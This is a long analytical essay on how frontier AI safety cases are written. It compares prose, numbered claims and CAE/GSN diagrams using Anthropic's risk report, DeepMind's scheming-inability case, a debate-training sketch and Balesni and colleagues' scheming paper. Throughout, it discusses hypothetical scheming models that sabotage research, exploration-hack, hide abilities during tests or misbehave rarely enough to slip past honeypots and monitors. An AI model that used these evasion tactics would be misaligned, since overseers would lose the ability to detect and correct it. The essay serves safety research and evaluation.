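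Claim 5 does better, because its four sub-claims seem to cover everything it is about: reversible harm from internal use, widespread poor work, irreversible harm from internal use, and harm from external use. This is partly why their headings are so long. The sub-claim about external use is the weakest, since Anthropic says only that mitigation there is "somewhat likely", though it adds that such harm is less likely to begin with. Still, two of the eight pathways involve other AI companies and major governments, which presumably use the models externally.

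### What the tree leaves out

Someone who read only the tree would miss the four limitations that Anthropic lists near the end of the section, each of which threatens a particular claim.

| Limitation | Claim it most directly threatens | Distance from the start of that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes | 1 | 40 pages |
| Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale | 3.1, which relies on experience with earlier models | 29 pages |
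| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | 3.4, which relies on the alignment assessment | 23 pages |
| Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | 4 | 17 pages |

These are defeaters, though they aren't labelled as such, and they appear late in the text, as CAE's supporters would predict. Anthropic could easily fix this without a diagram by printing a one-line warning under each claim, with a page reference.

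None of the four is mainly about Claims 6, 7 or 8. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls the arguments for Claims 7 and 8 "unsatisfying". According to the post, Anthropic supports Claim 7 largely by saying that it tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could come up with. Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is complete, and it is much like the side-claims that Goemans and colleagues struggled to support. Writing in prose doesn't make completeness any easier to establish, though Anthropic at least states it as a numbered claim and spends two pages on it.

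A two-page review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, follows the overall assessment. If Claude points out a mistake, people can check it, so the criticism is useful whatever Claude's motives are. Its approval would be much weaker evidence, because the argument is supposed to show that Anthropic's models aren't secretly undermining the company's oversight, and a model that was doing so would have a strong reason to approve.

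People outside the company have also reviewed the section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Whether a safety case uses prose or a diagram, reviewers who have only the document can test its reasoning but have to take the underlying facts largely on trust.

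### Does the prose hide a missing step?

The standard objection to prose is that authors can hide missing steps in it, often from themselves. A writer puts four true sentences in a row, begins the fifth with "taken together", and the reader assumes that the connection is sound. Claim 3 is a good place to test this, because so much depends on it. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims:

- **3.1:** Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is *unlikely*.
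- **3.2:** Experience with training that was designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is *somewhat unlikely*.
- **3.3:** It is *somewhat unlikely* that the training of these particular models produced it.
- **3.4:** The alignment assessment makes it *unlikely*.

Together, the four support the claim that such misalignment is *very unlikely*, which is stronger than any of them. This can be good reasoning. Four fairly reliable witnesses can make a conclusion very probable if they saw the event separately, but they add much less if they all heard about it from the same person.

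Anthropic's four lines of evidence are not very independent. According to the LessWrong post, 3.1 assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in earlier models, and 3.2 is supported partly by the claim that the resulting bad behaviour was not subtle, so would be easy to detect. Sub-claim 3.3 assumes that misalignment would have shown up during training before it appeared in use, and 3.4 assumes that the assessment gives a misaligned model plenty of chances to reveal itself. A model good enough at hiding its behaviour could defeat all four. The argument therefore needs a side-claim, something like "these lines of evidence would not all fail for the same reason", which is not among the four sub-claims. If Anthropic defends this step, it does so somewhere in twelve pages of discussion, without a numbered claim for a reviewer to object to.

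The objection to prose is therefore partly right. But the gap was easy to find, because the sub-claims have their own headings and the headings contain words such as "somewhat". In an ordinary essay it would have been much harder. Basic GSN would not require the author to defend the step either. CAE has a place for the missing side-claim, if the author remembers to fill it in. (How far "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" can add up to "very unlikely" is a separate question about uncertainty.)

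A careful reader can miss the gap even after rebuilding the argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that many of Anthropic's claims depend on Claim 1 and calls sub-claim 3.2 weak, but accepts Claim 3 because its four sub-claims make sense together. Writing the argument as a formula helped reveal the shared dependence, but the post still doesn't consider how that dependence affects Claim 3. This evidence comes from only one reader, not an experiment.

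Other outsiders have found weak inferences in Anthropic's prose. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, questioned a step much like 3.4 in an earlier update about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, because its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about an earlier model, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Like the LessWrong post, the review restated Anthropic's argument before judging it, in an opening synopsis. Perhaps everyone who reviews a long prose case has to do this. If so, the author could save time by doing it once. Balesni and colleagues did something like this when they published one example as both text and a diagram.

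### Greenblatt's objection to arguing for safety

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) argues that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report would compile the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company and discuss the biggest problems with how the company is handling it. Its purpose is to state how large the risk is, however large or small, whereas a safety case has to argue that the risk is small enough.

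Greenblatt worries about how arguing that a model is safe affects people's thinking, since someone who does this for months will tend to notice the evidence that supports their case. He expects that a focus on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk, though he adds that companies might suppress such evidence either way. He also expects developers to write bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing this out would be "sufficiently compelling to trigger strong action".

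That second argument is more about politics than psychology. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can refuse permission if the safety case isn't good enough. AI companies mostly judge their own safety cases. If nobody can stop a launch, pointing out that a company hasn't shown its system is safe may be less persuasive than describing how the system could go badly wrong.

A company could argue for safety in well-written prose and still have the problem Greenblatt describes. Risk reports are usually written in prose, but a company could also draw one as a tree of ways things might go wrong. His argument therefore doesn't favor prose over diagrams.

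Although Anthropic's document is called a risk report, its section on misalignment looks, by Greenblatt's definitions, more like a safety case inside one. All eight of the section's claims point towards safety, with words such as "unlikely", "low", "mitigated" and "sufficient", and Bowman explicitly called the pilot version a safety case. Greenblatt says that developers should plausibly try to write a safety case that the risk report includes and critiques, as long as it isn't the main focus. Anthropic's limitations section does some of that critique, but it has only two pages of doubts after about forty pages of claims, which isn't quite the balance Greenblatt describes.

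There is some evidence that arguing for low risk hasn't stopped Anthropic from reporting bad news. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of information, "some of it rather alarming", that it could have kept private. The company also raised its risk rating. But Greenblatt's worry is about the evidence that nobody looks for, and we can't see what Anthropic's employees would have looked for if they had been told to find the strongest case *against* their models.

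Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They therefore think Greenblatt is repeating a criticism that safety engineers have made for years, and that he supports their own complaint about AI safety cases.

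This reply deals with only part of the problem. Developers who gather evidence about risk from the start will probably have more of it, and will have it before a launch date makes it inconvenient. But the document still has to conclude that the system is acceptably safe, and a person who knows this on the first day can be as biased as one who learns it at the end. Feakins and colleagues also overstate Greenblatt's hostility. They report him as saying that safety cases are not useful tools, although he wants developers to try writing them.

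The "risk cases" that the Ministry of Defence rejected are a closer precedent for Greenblatt's proposal. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers originally designed them to replace safety cases. A risk report would do the same, so the ministry's reasons for rejecting risk cases would be worth knowing. But the ministry has less need of a document designed to alarm people, because it can refuse to buy an unsafe aircraft.

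### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and getting rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but for now OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complicated ways as they reach new levels of capability.

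This partly answers the York researchers' complaint that AI safety cases begin too late, because an argument that a developer must finish before training continues would cover the period in which the July incident happened. OpenAI also defines safety cases as evidence-based arguments "about risk", without saying that they must conclude the risk is low. Taken literally, that definition would include Greenblatt's risk reports.

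OpenAI doesn't mention a notation for the argument when it introduces the guidelines, which cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Neither does 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese-language summary for the news site Wallstreetcn. According to the summary, the guidelines require the argument to cover the model's training, the isolation of the systems it runs in, and monitoring. A different member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

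The dissent is a practical answer to Greenblatt, because someone is paid to look for evidence of risk. The veto also means that a bad safety case has consequences, at least if the leaders are willing to use it against their own company's schedule. Both would work equally well with an essay, a numbered list or a diagram, although a dissenter would probably prefer numbered claims.

One of the requirements would be harder to meet in prose. OpenAI wants a plan ready to pause every affected training run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. To use that plan, staff have to work out quickly which claims depended on the part that failed, and which runs depended on those claims. With several long prose cases, this would take a lot of reading. Kelly and McDermid recommended GSN for much the same task.

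## Does drawing the argument show where evidence is missing?

An author who draws a safety case in CAE has to put something under every claim, so a claim without evidence leaves an empty box that is hard to overlook. In prose, the author can go on to the next paragraph. Supporters of prose would reply that honest authors admit missing evidence in any format, and that an author who hasn't noticed a problem can fill a box as easily as a paragraph.

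Two documents allow a limited test of this, because each has both a diagram and a long discussion in text. Buhl and colleagues deliberately left two of the evidence boxes in their debate sketch blank. Balesni and colleagues explained the example in their scheming paper in prose and also drew it.

### What training by debate is for

AI developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when people can't tell which answers are good, for example because checking a model's research would take an expert weeks. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a human judge picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement to a smaller point, so the judge only has to settle the last one. If a debater can always beat a false claim by exposing what is wrong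 with it, debaters do best by being honest, and training should push the models towards honesty.

In the sketch, a developer uses debate to train an agent that does AI research inside the company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, perhaps by faking results. The argument that it won't has four key claims:

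1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. With so few errors, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because effective sabotage would take many bad actions.

The case needs all four claims. A single disastrous action would make the fourth claim false, so Buhl and colleagues limit the sketch to settings where no single action can do much damage.

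### Two blank boxes

The first blank box, E5.2, is under the first key claim. Even if training has settled down, it may have settled on something worse than the best play. One way this could happen is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that the training never reinforces them. A debater might never use a good counterargument, for instance, because it doesn't want people to know about it. Buhl and colleagues split this part of the argument into three claims:

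- **C4.1:** training could find the best play in a reasonable time.
- **C4.2:** exploration hacking is the main thing that might prevent this.
- **C4.3:** the agent is not exploration hacking.

They have no evidence for C4.2, which they call "mostly a hunch", so they leave its box blank. They name two other things that could go wrong. Training might get stuck on mediocre play without the model intending it (D5.3), and they have no good evidence against that. The model might also manipulate how training changes it (D5.2), but they think a system that is only slightly superhuman couldn't do this.

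This is what supporters of diagrams would hope for. Earlier in the paper, where Buhl and colleagues describe the training method in prose, they introduce exploration hacking as "a potential barrier" and immediately discuss ways of dealing with it. Few readers of that passage would ask whether it is the *main* barrier. The diagram makes that assumption explicit in C4.2 and shows no support for it.

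The other blank box, E5.5, is under the second key claim. Debate is supposed to give the same answers as an imaginary process, infeasible in practice, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. Training can only get the agent close to this, so small variations in the probabilities that go into the process must not change its final answer. Buhl and colleagues call this "stability" and aren't yet sure how to show that it holds.

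But a lack of stability might not be dangerous. In the version of debate Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a "prover" breaks its case into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. If a question is unstable, the agent returns no answer, which is unhelpful but safe. The diagram makes stability look essential because of how they word the second key claim. In one version, the agent *makes mistakes* in at most a small fraction of cases; in another, it *gives accurate answers* in all but a small fraction. An agent that often gives no answer could meet the first standard but fail the second, and by their explanation only the second needs stability.

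*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which appeared a month after the sketch, supports this explanation. Obfuscated arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. The paper proves that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable way to break the problem down, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover even without a stable breakdown. It doesn't show that real research questions have stable breakdowns, so E5.5 would still be blank today. But anyone who read the two blanks as equally urgent safety problems would have misjudged one of them.

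### Boxes with something in them

The diagram doesn't show the sketch's most serious gap, because the box for the missing evidence is filled in. C4.3 is the claim that the agent is not exploration hacking. Its evidence, E5.3, would be a set of "exploration guarantees" showing that the agent hasn't passed up large rewards by refusing to explore. Nobody knows how to get such guarantees. Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas, such as training one debater further while freezing the other and checking whether the frozen one starts to lose. In the text, they call the lack of guarantees "a major gap in our current sketch".

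A blank box in this diagram therefore means that the authors couldn't say what *kind* of evidence would support the claim. It doesn't show where evidence is missing, because a sketch about a hypothetical system lacks nearly all its evidence. The blanks are useful, but they are a poor guide to which parts of the argument are weakest.

| Box | Claim it supports | What the authors put there | What they say about it in the text |
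|---|---|---|---|
| E5.1 | Training can find the best play in a reasonable time | A mathematical result about simpler games | Weak, since debate is not one of those games |
| E5.2 | Exploration hacking is the main obstacle | Nothing | Mostly a hunch |
| E5.3 | The agent is not exploration hacking | Exploration guarantees | Nobody knows how to get them |
| E5.4 | The structure of debate leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Their version of debate has a known loophole |
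| E5.5 | Small variations don't change the answer | Nothing | Perhaps unnecessary for safety |
| E4X.1 | There are no further ways for the imaginary process to give false answers | Enough red-teaming (people trying to find problems) | No doubts mentioned |

E5.2 and E4X.1 both support a claim that the authors haven't overlooked an important problem, much like the unsupported side-claims in the cyber template. E5.2 is blank. E4X.1 contains "enough red-teaming", but that red-teaming is as hypothetical as everything else in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues could have written "threat modelling" in E5.2, which would have made the diagram look more complete without improving the argument. They deserve credit for leaving it blank, since the gap is visible more because of their choice than because of CAE.

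The loophole in E5.4 is that a debater could use the same word in two senses in different parts of its case. A judge who saw only one part wouldn't notice, so the debater could win with a false argument. The authors flag this problem in their notation as defeater D5.5, but they discuss no defeater for E5.3. A reader who scanned the diagram for blank boxes and defeaters would find several real problems but could miss the one the authors consider major.

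Later research has made that gap look more important. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to resist this kind of training can do so, and that frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration. These findings don't fill in E5.2, though, because they show only that one failure is possible, not that it is the main one.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They could have shown this in the diagram fairly easily by marking each box as evidence they have, evidence they know they need, or evidence they can't yet describe. Without those marks, readers need the text to tell E5.3 apart from a box for which a developer could soon supply the evidence.

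### The scheming argument that nobody drew

The simplest argument in Balesni and colleagues' paper, scheming inability, is that a model is safe from scheming because it can't scheme. They make this argument only in text, and it fails in the worked example they drew. The imaginary agent in that example does well on most tests of whether it can scheme openly and shows some basic ability to disguise its reasoning. Since people won't always be watching it, the developer gives up on the argument. The developer then argues that the agent couldn't do much harm, but gives that up too when the agent succeeds in about half of its simulated attacks.

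A reviewer would want to know that the developer tried two arguments for safety and that both failed. The prose includes this because it recounts events in order. The numbered outline and the diagram omit it because they contain only the arguments the developer kept. An author could add the failed arguments as defeated claims, but CAE includes no prompt to do so.

In the text, scheming inability depends on five assumptions:

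1. The developer has identified all the relevant dangerous abilities.
2. The tests cover all of them.
3. The tests are realistic enough to predict what the model would do in use.
4. The testers have brought out the model's full ability, and the model isn't deliberately doing badly.
5. A model that can't scheme can't cause the same kinds of harm in some other way.

Balesni and colleagues give reasons to doubt each of these. On the fifth, they point out that someone could train a model to plant flaws in code even if the model could never have come up with the plan itself.

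The argument is easy to put into CAE:

- **Claim:** The model will not cause a catastrophe through scheming.
  - **Argument (substitution):** Inability to scheme stands in for safety from scheming.
    - **Side-claim:** A model that can't scheme can't cause this harm in another way. (Assumption 5)
    - **Claim:** The model can't scheme.
      - **Argument (substitution):** Failing the tests stands in for inability.
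        - **Side-claim:** The tests are complete and realistic, and they bring out the model's full ability. (Assumptions 1 to 4)
        - **Side-claim:** The pass mark is low enough. (*Not among the five*)
        - **Claim:** The model fails the tests.

All five assumptions have an obvious place, so the conversion mostly confirms that the text was thorough. It also reveals a new gap, which is the lack of a reason for the pass mark. In an appendix, Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model lacks the ability to scheme if it can't consistently pass more than half of some example tests. They think the difficulty of the tests they chose leaves a safety margin, but they don't explain why the line should be at half. They say elsewhere that a real safety case would need "meaningful capability thresholds", so they were aware of the general problem.

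Anyone who uses the cyber template as a checklist will notice this omission, because the template has a side-claim about thresholds and this argument doesn't. The shape of the diagram didn't reveal it, however, and a plain-text checklist would have worked just as well.

### Honeypots in prose and in outline

Balesni and colleagues did draw another of their arguments, which they call alignment via evaluation. The argument is that the agent probably won't try to poison any data, because it behaves well in honeypots. These are staged situations that tempt the agent to misbehave, for instance by seeming to let it copy itself to an outside server. In the example, the agent makes safe and honest choices in 99.9 per cent of 1,000 honeypots. The developer also uses probes, which monitor activity inside the model, to check whether it is only pretending to be aligned.

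| Assumption | In the prose | In the outline that they drew |
|---|---|---|
| The honeypots are varied enough | Yes | Yes |
| The monitoring would detect a model that was only pretending | Yes | Yes |
| The agent will stay aligned throughout deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing during deployment will select for situations that lead to scheming | Yes | No |
| Nobody will steal or tamper with the model | Yes | Not spelled out |
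| The agent doesn't misbehave so rarely that the test would miss it | Yes, as a doubt | No |
| The honeypots are more tempting than real opportunities | Partly | Yes |
| The developer would recognise all the bad behaviour in the test | Taken for granted | Yes |

The outline improves on the prose by stating an assumption that the prose leaves implicit. The prose reports how often the agent behaved well as if good behaviour were easy to recognise, but subtle sabotage can look like ordinary work. When Balesni and colleagues split "the agent will be caught" into separate claims about its behaviour and its reasoning, they had to state that monitors and human reviewers would catch all the bad behaviour.

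But the outline also omits some of the doubts that Balesni and colleagues raise in the prose. They warn that a scheming model might act on only one in every 10,000 good opportunities. Such a model would have about a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of misbehaving at least once in 1,000 honeypots. The probes might still catch it reasoning about when to act, but then the argument depends heavily on the probes. Balesni and colleagues say that arguments from this kind of evidence are mostly unvalidated.

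Neither version deals with the remaining 0.1 per cent. If the developer ran each honeypot once, the agent did something unsafe or dishonest in one of them. The developer in the example investigates every case where the probes found signs of pretence, but Balesni and colleagues don't describe anyone investigating this failure. If a model misbehaves only rarely, such a failure could be the evidence the test was meant to find. The outline instead includes a rate of "at most 0.1%" as support for the claim that the agent is unlikely to attack. The prose explanation, the numbered claims and the diagram all have this problem.

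The outline is also less informative than the prose about missing evidence. Balesni and colleagues state in a single note that it omits the evidence for the arguments. The note covers the whole outline, so readers can't use it to tell claims that a developer could support with a week's work from claims that depend on an unsolved research problem. They explain in the prose which methods are new and untested, and that the assumptions behind the honeypot argument have not yet been met.

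### A box that looked full

In 2025, Google DeepMind drew a diagram of its scheming inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed the argument over three months, each working about a day a week. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

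The claim about stealth depends on another claim, that people working under the company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither. The closest thing they found was a short paragraph saying that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers call this "an intuitive analogy".

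A blank box would have been more informative, because the diagram gives the support an impressive label, while readers of the text can see that it is only a paragraph long. In a similar case, DeepMind labelled the evidence that a dangerous model would need basic situational awareness "expert consensus", but the reviewers thought the sources supported only the weaker claim that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

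The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the claim about oversight and offered two. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion unless there are many casualties. The CrowdStrike failure is well above that threshold and happened without any stealth.

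This evidence box is even more important because of the top claim in DeepMind's diagram. The claim covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, while the text is mostly about severe harm from scheming. The reviewers understood this difference to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broader claim therefore depends on oversight working, which the missing threat modelling was supposed to show.

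Drawing the argument didn't make DeepMind supply every side-claim either. The reviewers found some missing, and some defeaters unanswered. Robin Bloomfield, one of CAE's main developers, was on the review team, so it's not surprising that they held the diagram to a strict standard. They also assessed the case as if it had to support a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one.

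### Drawing, splitting or just writing?

Making their sketch helped Buhl and colleagues think more clearly, but that benefit could have come from drawing the diagram, splitting broad claims into narrower ones, or writing the argument down. The benefit was substantial, since the sketch formed the basis of the alignment section of the AI Security Institute's research agenda.

The people involved mostly seem to credit breaking claims into smaller parts. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), a co-author of the sketch, describes dividing broad safety claims into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel. UK AISI plans to break down other approaches to alignment in the same way and use the sketches to find "specific holes and gaps". Neither working in parallel nor finding gaps requires a diagram.

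The best examples from the two test cases also suggest that splitting a claim into smaller ones shows where evidence is missing. Buhl and colleagues exposed the gap at E5.2 by separating the claim that exploration hacking is the main problem from the claim that it isn't happening. Balesni and colleagues did much the same with the claim that the agent will be caught. A numbered list would show the result equally well in both cases, for example with "evidence: none yet" written under C4.2.

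Some of the benefit may come from writing alone. Bowman's team at Anthropic discovered new constraints while writing a case with no diagram, and Buhl and colleagues discuss gaps in exploration guarantees and stability in plain prose in their introduction. But people often write introductions last, so Buhl and colleagues may have found these gaps while drawing and described them in prose afterwards. We can't tell from the finished paper.

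The DeepMind review has a similar problem. The reviewers report that many of their concerns were already evident when they first read the case, before any structured analysis. But they had spent the previous week studying CAE, and the case contained a CAE diagram, so their report doesn't show that experts can do without the structure.

So drawing itself does fairly little to show where evidence is missing. CAE requires every claim to be supported by evidence or further claims, which makes it harder to forget the evidence altogether than in a numbered outline. But an argument can follow this rule without a diagram, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues followed a similar one in text by marking each piece of evidence with [E]. In a case with dozens of claims, a diagram might plausibly make an unsupported claim easier to spot, but none of these examples tests that.

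Without a comparison group, the examples can show only what is possible. Authors who draw their argument can expose a gap that their prose passes over, but they can also hide one behind a label. We don't know how often either happens, or what the same people would have noticed if they had written numbered claims instead. The sketches are also unusually favourable examples, because their authors wanted to find open research problems and so had good reason to point out gaps. A company that wants permission to release a model has the opposite incentive, and would benefit if a box labelled "threat modelling" hid a gap.

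A proper test would give several teams the same safety technique and the same evidence, and randomly assign each team to write an essay, a numbered list or a diagram. Independent experts could then count how many of the important gaps each team found. Comparing the lists with the essays would show the effect of splitting claims, and comparing the diagrams with the lists would show the effect of drawing. Judging by E5.2 and the honeypot outline, splitting would probably matter more.

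## Do the diagrams hide how uncertain the claims are?

Splitting a claim into narrower ones can expose gaps, but it can also make an argument look stronger than it is. Each narrower claim may seem fairly safe while the doubts about all of them add up. Readers can easily miss this in the published diagrams, because the claims in most boxes are presented as either true or false.

Buhl and colleagues say they stated the claims in the debate sketch without probabilities "for simple presentation", and that probabilistic claims would be preferable in a real safety case. Goemans and colleagues admit that their cyber template treats any claim with support as 100 per cent true. They suggest, as a topic for further research, that assigning a probability to each claim "might improve the accuracy" of the case.

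Buhl and colleagues want probabilities in the wording of the claims. Some of their claims already have something similar, such as the claim that the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Goemans and colleagues instead suggest a number for how likely each claim is to be true. A developer might need both, because it could be 70 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares confidence in a claim to confidence in a weather forecast. We are 95 per cent confident in a forecast of sun tomorrow because such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20.

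### Four claims at 90 per cent

The argument in the debate sketch depends on four key claims, all of which must be true. If a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in each one (an invented figure) and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

Each of the four claims has a 10 per cent chance of being false. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims depend on each other can still work out that the whole argument has between a 60 and a 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance is 60 per cent if no two claims are ever false together, because the four chances of error then add up to 40 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if the claims are only ever false together.

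The figure for the debate sketch would probably be above 66 per cent, because some of its claims could fail for the same reason. The second key claim needs human judges to reward correct answers reliably, and the third relies on continued training with the same rewards, so bad judging would undermine both. When claims share a weakness like this, the whole argument is more likely to hold than if they failed independently, because one false claim already defeats a case that needs every claim, and a second makes no difference.

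None of these figures is the probability that the system is safe. They measure confidence in the argument, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. The agent in the debate sketch might have no wish to sabotage anything, for instance, even if its training had failed in the way the reviewer feared. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two:

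overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 66 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.35 per cent, or 35 times the 1 in 10,000 that the argument supports. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

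This makes very strict safety targets hard to meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* used an example target of a yearly risk below one in ten million. To meet it, a developer that was 99 per cent confident in its argument would still need the yearly risk to be below about 1 in 100,000 if the argument were wrong, and the argument itself can't establish that.

### When one strong argument is enough

Balesni and colleagues break down the risk from scheming into three factors:

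P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, if it does)

The factors are the chances of things going wrong, so one low factor makes the whole product low. If the last factor is 1 per cent, the total can't be more than 1 per cent, even if the model certainly can scheme and certainly will. In the paper's worked example, the developer has to stop arguing that its agent can't scheme, but it can set the first factor to 1 and rely on the other two. In the debate sketch, by contrast, a single weak claim limits the whole case. If a reviewer is 99 per cent confident in three of the key claims and 50 per cent in the fourth, their confidence in the argument can't be above 50 per cent.

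Each factor in the formula is conditional on the one before it, so the formula doesn't assume that the factors are independent. But this makes them harder to estimate. The last factor is about a model that is actively scheming, which might hide its abilities during the tests used to estimate it.

Balesni and colleagues say that three of their arguments depend on testers having brought out the model's full ability: that it can't scheme, that it couldn't cause serious harm, and that the developer's controls would stop it. These arguments concern the first and last factors, so poor testing could make both factors look too low. Suppose tests put each factor at 10 per cent, which limits the total risk to 1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the testers missed the model's real abilities and that both factors are actually close to 1, the limit rises to about 6 per cent. The increase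 is large because the same failure weakens two arguments that were supposed to back each other up.

Balesni and colleagues don't put their own numbers into the formula. They say that numerical estimates from current methods "would very likely be miscalibrated", and offer the formula as a way to structure the reasoning. That use is sensible, because a reader can learn from it which arguments are alternatives without having to believe any particular figure.

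### Alternatives and shared assumptions on the page

In the outline of their worked example, Balesni and colleagues put two claims under the claim that the agent is unlikely to poison any data. One is that it probably couldn't, and the other is that it probably wouldn't try. By their formula, either claim alone would suffice if it were strong enough. The debate sketch also puts its four key claims under a single claim, but its case needs all four.

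Balesni and colleagues explain in the prose that the evidence about whether the agent would try is a separate line of reasoning, but isn't enough for a safety case by itself because the science behind it is too immature. The claim's position in the outline doesn't show this. The GSN diagram by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had a similar ambiguity, so the problem isn't limited to CAE.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the relationship between claims can matter. They take three claims, with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent, and use several methods to calculate the confidence in the claim above them.

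| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61.2% |
| All needed, each building on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 85% |
| Each covers the whole risk, but the weaker ones add nothing new | The highest of the three | 90% |
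| Each covers the whole risk, with independent flaws | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 99.7% |

(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence in the second and third claims once the earlier ones are known to be true.)

A diagram with three boxes under a fourth could represent any of these rows. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the complex dependencies between claims are "not represented in assurance arguments". When the dependencies matter, they recommend also drawing a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect the probability of which others. Software can't produce this network from the safety case, because the safety case doesn't contain the necessary information.

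Authors can still record the simpler relationships. Bloomfield and Rushby label one argument node as a decomposition "for diversity" and another as one "for partitioning", and they use side-claims to address whether the parts are separate and complete. A GSN author could put the same information in a strategy, and a prose author needs only a sentence such as "either of these would be enough". A numbered list is no better than a diagram here, since indenting two claims under a third doesn't show whether the argument needs both.

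Shared assumptions are a little easier to show. In GSN, an assumption near the top of a branch covers everything below it. In the CAE cyber template, evidence E8.3 is extra training meant to bring out the model's abilities. It supports both the claim that testers tried hard enough and the claim that the model wasn't holding back, so both claims lose support if the training was done badly. The repeated label makes this shared dependence fairly easy to spot. Balesni and colleagues do something similar in a text table, repeating the requirement for thorough testing under each of the three arguments that need it.

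These methods work only if the author has noticed the connection. If the same team bases two sets of tests on the same mistaken idea of how an attacker works, the results will probably have different labels and look like separate evidence.

### Numbers for the cyber template

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to quantify confidence in part of the cyber template. It uses Assurance 2.0, in which the reviewer first checks the logic, then looks for defeaters, then judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Probabilities are supposed to come only after the argument passes the logic check.

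The paper expands C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, with a hypothetical deadline. The developer has to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down. This supplies some of the timing that the original template left out. The calculation needs seven probabilities, which are all illustrative:

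| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case | 90% | 90% | 81% |
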